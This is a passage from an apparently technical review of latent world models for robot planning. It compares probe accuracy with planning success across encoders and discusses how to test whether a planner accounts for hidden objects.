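The planner still chooses to move right. A probe could detect the coin perfectly, yet the planner would act the same way if the box were empty. The coin would affect the planner's choice only if the predictor predicted different values for different actions.

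This step is weaker for things that an action visibly changes. The distance covers every feature, so if the model predicts that a push will move a cup, the cup's new position affects the distance. The size of that effect depends on how many features change and by how much. A small cup may occupy a few of the 256 tokens in a frame and the arm many more, so a plan that puts the arm in the right place could have a smaller distance than one that moves the cup correctly. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) notes that in every joint-embedding world model deployed so far, researchers write this distance by hand after training. It proposes S-JEPA, a model whose training objective is also used to score plans.

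A planner can fail because it uses the wrong measure of distance to the goal, even when its predictions are right. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) argues that the straight-line distance between two sets of features is a poor measure of progress. In Two-Room, for example, the agent may have to move away from its target to get through the door. The paper instead measures distance along a network of neighbouring states from recorded episodes, which gives near-perfect success on Two-Room and Reacher. On Cube and Push-T, where the agent has to touch and move things, the method still falls short even with an oracle predictor, which makes no mistakes.

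The way V-JEPA 2-AC plans supports the fourth step. In the planning objective as Assran and colleagues write it, predictions start from only the current frame and arm state. An object completely hidden in that frame can therefore affect the plan only through visible traces, such as a bulge in a cloth. The robot still picked up and placed cups in 16 of 20 trials, so that task evidently doesn't require memory of hidden objects. These successes are not evidence that V-JEPA 2-AC has object permanence, and they don't show how it would perform if the cup were in a closed drawer.

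However, there is a strong case that planning depends on good features. If the encoder gives two situations identical features, and the arm is in the same state, each action gets the same score in both. The planner then has no basis for treating them differently, however good its search is. Assran and colleagues also write that a planner of this kind is limited by what its features encode. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) gives an example in which SIGReg prevented collapse, but the encoder still left out physical variables needed for planning. Also training the encoder to predict such variables improved both the model's predictions and its planning.

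Good features are therefore necessary for planning, but not sufficient.

### Probes and planning success in the same models

The most direct way to test the link between recognising impossible events and planning actions is to measure both in the same models. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) froze six encoders and trained the same kind of diffusion model on each encoder's features to predict the results of a robot's actions, using about 60,000 recorded demonstrations. Three of the encoders (VAE, VA-VAE and Cosmos) learned to compress and reconstruct pixels, and the other three are general-purpose vision models.

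The researchers used a probe to try to recover the robot's actions from the encoder's features. For the planning test, they used the cross-entropy method to search for actions whose predicted result matched a recorded one, then measured how far these were from the robot's actual actions. They also ran OpenVLA, an existing robot policy, inside each world model and had two AI models judge from the generated video whether it succeeded. The table gives the results for the smallest version of the world model. The probe and planning figures are for four-step sequences.

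| Encoder | Action probe (correlation) | Planning error | Policy success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.865 | 0.424 | 34.4 |
| Web-DINO | 0.845 | 0.474 | 21.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.793 | 0.523 | 32.5 |
| VA-VAE | 0.744 | 0.543 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos | 0.673 | 0.661 | 24.4 |
| VAE | 0.478 | 0.612 | 16.9 |

The probe and the planning test rank the encoders almost identically, with only the last two swapped (rank correlation 0.94). The correlation drops to 0.66 for single-step sequences, and the correlation between the four-step probe and policy success is 0.71. With six encoders, a correlation below about 0.89 could easily be due to chance.

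This is good evidence that features from which actions are easy to read are also easier to plan with. But the probe and the planning test both measure how well actions can be recovered, so their results should agree. Nilaksh and colleagues did not measure intuitive physics, and the policy succeeded in generated video, not on a robot.

Probes for the positions of objects and agents are closer to a physics test, and they predict planning less well. The next table compares their accuracy with planning results from Maes and colleagues and from Fu and colleagues. The first two rows give the correlation between the linear probe's estimates and the true values, and the last two give the share of variation the probe explains.

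| Task and probed quantity | Probe score | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, agent's position | LeWorldModel 0.996, PLDM 0.996, DINO-WM 0.824 | LeWorldModel does worst |
| Push-T, block's angle | DINO-WM 0.979, LeWorldModel 0.902 | LeWorldModel does better |
| Puzzle, state of the objects | LeWorldModel 0.60, LeWAM 0.37 | 10.0% vs. 74.0% |
| Push-T, state of the objects | LeWAM 0.90, without SIGReg 0.88 | 97.3% vs. 72.0% |

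LeWorldModel plans worse than its rivals on Two-Room, even though it encodes the agent's position almost perfectly. It also passed the surprise test there, as its error rose when objects made impossible jumps. Maes and colleagues conclude that the weakness in planning does not come from a less informative representation, and suggest the predictor or the planning procedure as the cause.

The Puzzle result is weaker evidence because LeWAM has a policy and LeWorldModel does not. When both models use the same search and no policy, the probe and planning results agree better. On Push-T, LeWorldModel has the better object probe and plans better. On Cube, the models tie on the object probe at 0.99, but LeWAM plans better. The robot's own position and actions are also easier to read from LeWAM's features on all four tasks that Fu and colleagues probed. That might help planning, or it might just reflect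 LeWAM's training on actions.

None of these three studies tested its models on IntPhys, GRASP or InfLevel, so they don't show whether intuitive-physics scores correlate with planning success. To find out, researchers could train the same action-conditioned predictor on each of a range of encoders, then compare the encoders' IntPhys scores with their success at planning tasks that involve hidden objects. Tasks in which every object stays visible would reveal little about object permanence, because a planner can complete them without it.

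### What a probe can show about a planning agent

Suppose someone trains a probe on the encoder's features to find out whether a robot will take account of a glass behind a box. If even a strong probe can't detect the glass, a planner that receives only those features may lack the information it needs to account for it. However, the probe could also have failed because it had too few training examples.

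If the probe detects the glass, the inspector could check whether the predictor retains information about it by applying a second probe to the features predicted for each candidate action. If the predictor accounts for the glass falling when the arm pushes the box, the features it predicts for that action should differ from those for the other actions. The inspector would need to train this second probe on predictions whose outcomes are known.

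V-JEPA 2-AC may correctly predict that the arm will knock the glass over and still choose that plan, because it scores plans only by comparing the final predicted state with the goal image. If the glass rolls out of view, the final predicted features may be much the same as if it had never been there. If the goal image does not show the glass, a plan that removes it could even score better than one that leaves it standing.

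To test whether the glass affects the robot's choice, the inspector could run the planner with and without the glass in the scene, or edit the features that encode it, and compare how the planner ranks the candidate actions. If the ranking stays the same in scenes where it should change, the planner is not using the information about the glass.
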